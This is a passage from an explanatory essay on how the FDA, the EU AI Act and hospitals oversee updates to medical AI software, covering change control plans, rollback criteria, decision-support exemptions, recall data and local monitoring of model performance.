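The FDA suggests further questions for companies to consider, but companies can answer no to them. Some would matter to a doctor who had learned the old version, such as whether the version number will appear when she reviews an output, whether she can read the new labelling before the update or decline the update, and whether the company will run earlier patients' data through the new model and report clinically important differences. That last step would show her which of her own patients now get a different answer.

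After release, the company monitors performance and harm to patients, and its plan may include criteria for returning to the previous version. For example, the company might agree to do so if hospitals confirm 20 newly missed fractures in children within three months. The rollback is also an update, so doctors need another notice. Without it, those who had come to rely on the new version's better results in adults would trust the restored version too much.

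### Where a comprehensibility test could go

The FDA does not specifically ask companies to test whether clinicians can predict an updated device's outputs and errors. It comes closest in the 2024 edition's questions about extra testing, which include whether users need to interact with the device and how the company might need to address clinical usability. The FDA also wants users to interpret changed outputs correctly. A company could respond with either a comprehension test or a page of release notes.

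The test would fit between the performance evaluation and the release. Doctors who know the old fracture software could read the notice and then predict the new version's outputs and errors, as in the trial proposed earlier. The plan might allow the company to release the update only if the doctors recognised wrong outputs at least as often as they did with the old version, within an agreed margin.

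Such a test would be voluntary, but a company that included it in an authorised plan would have to carry it out. This would make the company's promise to test unusually reliable. Companies would also have a reason not to make that promise, since a failed test would delay a more accurate model. A compromise would be to require the test only for updates that change many answers, perhaps using a disclosure threshold like Ferrario and Hatherley's.

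Some changes that affect how easily doctors understand a device would fall outside the plan, because a plan covers only changes that would otherwise need a new application. If a company concludes that a redesigned heat map or a new comparison group for SHAP values could not significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it can make the change and document it internally. Doctors might find that change more confusing than a small retraining.

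### Software that doctors can check for themselves

Some software needs no plan because US law does not class it as a device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is exempt if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as test results or guidelines.
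- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software.

On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on these conditions, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The FDA reissued the current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 29 January with a minor correction.

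The fracture software cannot qualify because it analyses images. A score that adds up points for a few blood tests might qualify, but only if doctors use it for decisions that are not urgent. The FDA considers professionals unlikely to have time to review the basis for advice when a decision is critical and time-sensitive. Software that detects sepsis and sounds an alarm is therefore a device, however clear its explanations are. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has still not defined when a decision counts as time-critical.

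For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends a plain-language description of the inputs, the method and the data behind it, and the results of clinical validation. It also recommends that the output flag missing or unexpected patient data, a likely source of problems in the systems Kopanitsa studied.

In one of the FDA's examples, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its labelling describes its purpose, users and outputs, and its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The software still counts as a device because the doctor cannot tell which information it takes from the patient's record or which variables most influenced its advice. The doctor also lacks the details needed to judge whether its results apply to her patients.

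### When an update obscures the basis

Suppose a clinic uses an exempt point score to help plan care for patients with chronic kidney disease, and the supplier replaces it with a neural network that is more accurate but shows only its recommendation. The new version would resemble the mammogram software, so it would probably lose the exemption and need FDA authorisation.

The supplier might try to keep the exemption by displaying SHAP values for the most important inputs. The FDA does not say in its recommendations whether an approximate, post-hoc explanation of a model is enough. It mentions that developers may sometimes need usability testing, but most of the recommendations concern what information the doctor receives. Experiments have repeatedly found that people given an explanation still fail to predict a model's outputs or notice its faults.

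A more ordinary update would change the basis for an output without hiding it, as when the new version in the earlier SHAP example gave less weight to C-reactive protein. Each version could meet the fourth condition by letting a doctor review the reasons for its current output, even if she could not find out why the old version gave a different figure.

Exempt software is not a device, so the labelling and notices that come with a PCCP do not apply to it. As a result, some of the software that is easiest for doctors to understand has the weakest FDA safeguards against unexplained change.

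### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under device law. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, which Article 3 defines as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider specified and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

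The EU approach is close to the American one. The fracture company could plan its retraining in advance in both places, but adding detection of collapsed lungs would probably require a new assessment in the EU as well.

The Act addresses feedback loops more directly than the FDA does. Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. It is less clear whether this covers a locked model that developers retrain once a year, although annual retraining created a loop in the earlier hospital alert example.

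Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output, and its instructions must describe any changes planned in advance. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias and overrule the system. Of these rules, Article 14 comes closest to requiring that a system be understandable, but it concerns what the system's design makes possible, and the Act sets no test of whether a doctor actually understands a new version.

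Medical device makers do not have to meet these high-risk duties until 2 August 2028. The original date was 2 August 2027, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed it. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most high-risk duties do not apply directly. The EU would then introduce such requirements through device law.

### What device records reveal

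In *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024), Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues examined updates to AI devices authorised by the FDA. They found that fewer than 2% of the devices were reported as retrained on new data, while nearly a quarter were reported as having new functions or marketing claims. Doctors who use these devices may therefore have encountered new functions more often than models openly reported as retrained.

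The figure is based on what companies reported, so it may underestimate how often they retrain. The public record might not mention a retraining that a company considered too minor to need an application. PCCPs could increase the amount of unrecorded retraining, because they are meant to let companies retrain without applying again. The FDA names each authorised plan in its letter to the company and recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes. Researchers can use these documents to count the devices with permission to change, but would need version histories to find out which devices changed.

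Wu and colleagues also tested models that detect collapsed lungs. The AUC fell by as much as 0.18 at new hospitals. Retraining on local data recovered up to 0.23, but the retrained models did much worse at the original hospital. An update that helps new customers could therefore harm patients at the original hospital, where doctors know the software best.

Recall records from before modern medical AI suggest that changing software is risky even when it does not learn. In *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), the FDA reviewed 3,140 device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 to software failures. In 192 of those (79%), the company had introduced the defect while changing the software after its first release.

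*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), by Lee and colleagues, linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors. These figures are less specific than earlier ones because they group recalls by type of fault and don't show whether an update caused it.

Incident reports are likely to miss many of the errors that concern Hatherley. The FDA asks companies how they will track misdiagnoses that do not meet the criteria for an adverse event, which implies that ordinary reporting can miss them. If a doctor trusts an updated model too much and a colleague corrects her mistake the next morning, there may be no report. Even a full report would help only if it recorded which version she was using and whether she knew about the update.

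### Approving updates inside the hospital

A national regulator cannot check how every update performs in every hospital. In *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022), Jean Feng, Rachael Phillips and colleagues propose that hospitals create units to monitor their AI and oversee changes to it. The units would include clinicians, data scientists and other staff, and would build on existing quality improvement teams.

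They recommend methods from *statistical process control*, which factories use to separate real faults from normal variation. Suppose a model issues 100 alerts a week, and 70% are usually correct. Chance alone will almost always keep the weekly figure between about 56% and 84%, so a week at 50% calls for an investigation. A lasting fall to 65% would stay inside those limits, so to detect it the unit would need a chart that adds up small differences from week to week.

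Such a unit could also run each new version alongside the old one before doctors see it. It could list the local patients for whom the model's answer changed and write a notice based on what its own doctors had learned to expect. The same comparison could reveal updates that a supplier had not announced. Wu and colleagues' results are a good reason to test locally, since a model that improves at one hospital can get worse at another.

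The main objection is that many hospitals lack the staff to check each update. If a hospital used 20 AI tools, each updated twice a year, and checking each new version took 40 hours, the work would take 1,600 hours a year. That is close to a full-time job, not counting the time needed to test doctors' understanding. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), by Nong and colleagues, found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% had evaluated a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with more money were more likely to do these checks.

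Small hospitals could share a unit, although it would still need cases from each of them. They could also ask suppliers to run every update on a few hundred local cases and send back the answers that changed, leaving a doctor perhaps 20 or 30 cases to review. If no one can do even this review, a hospital with the right to decline an update has no good basis for deciding whether to decline it.
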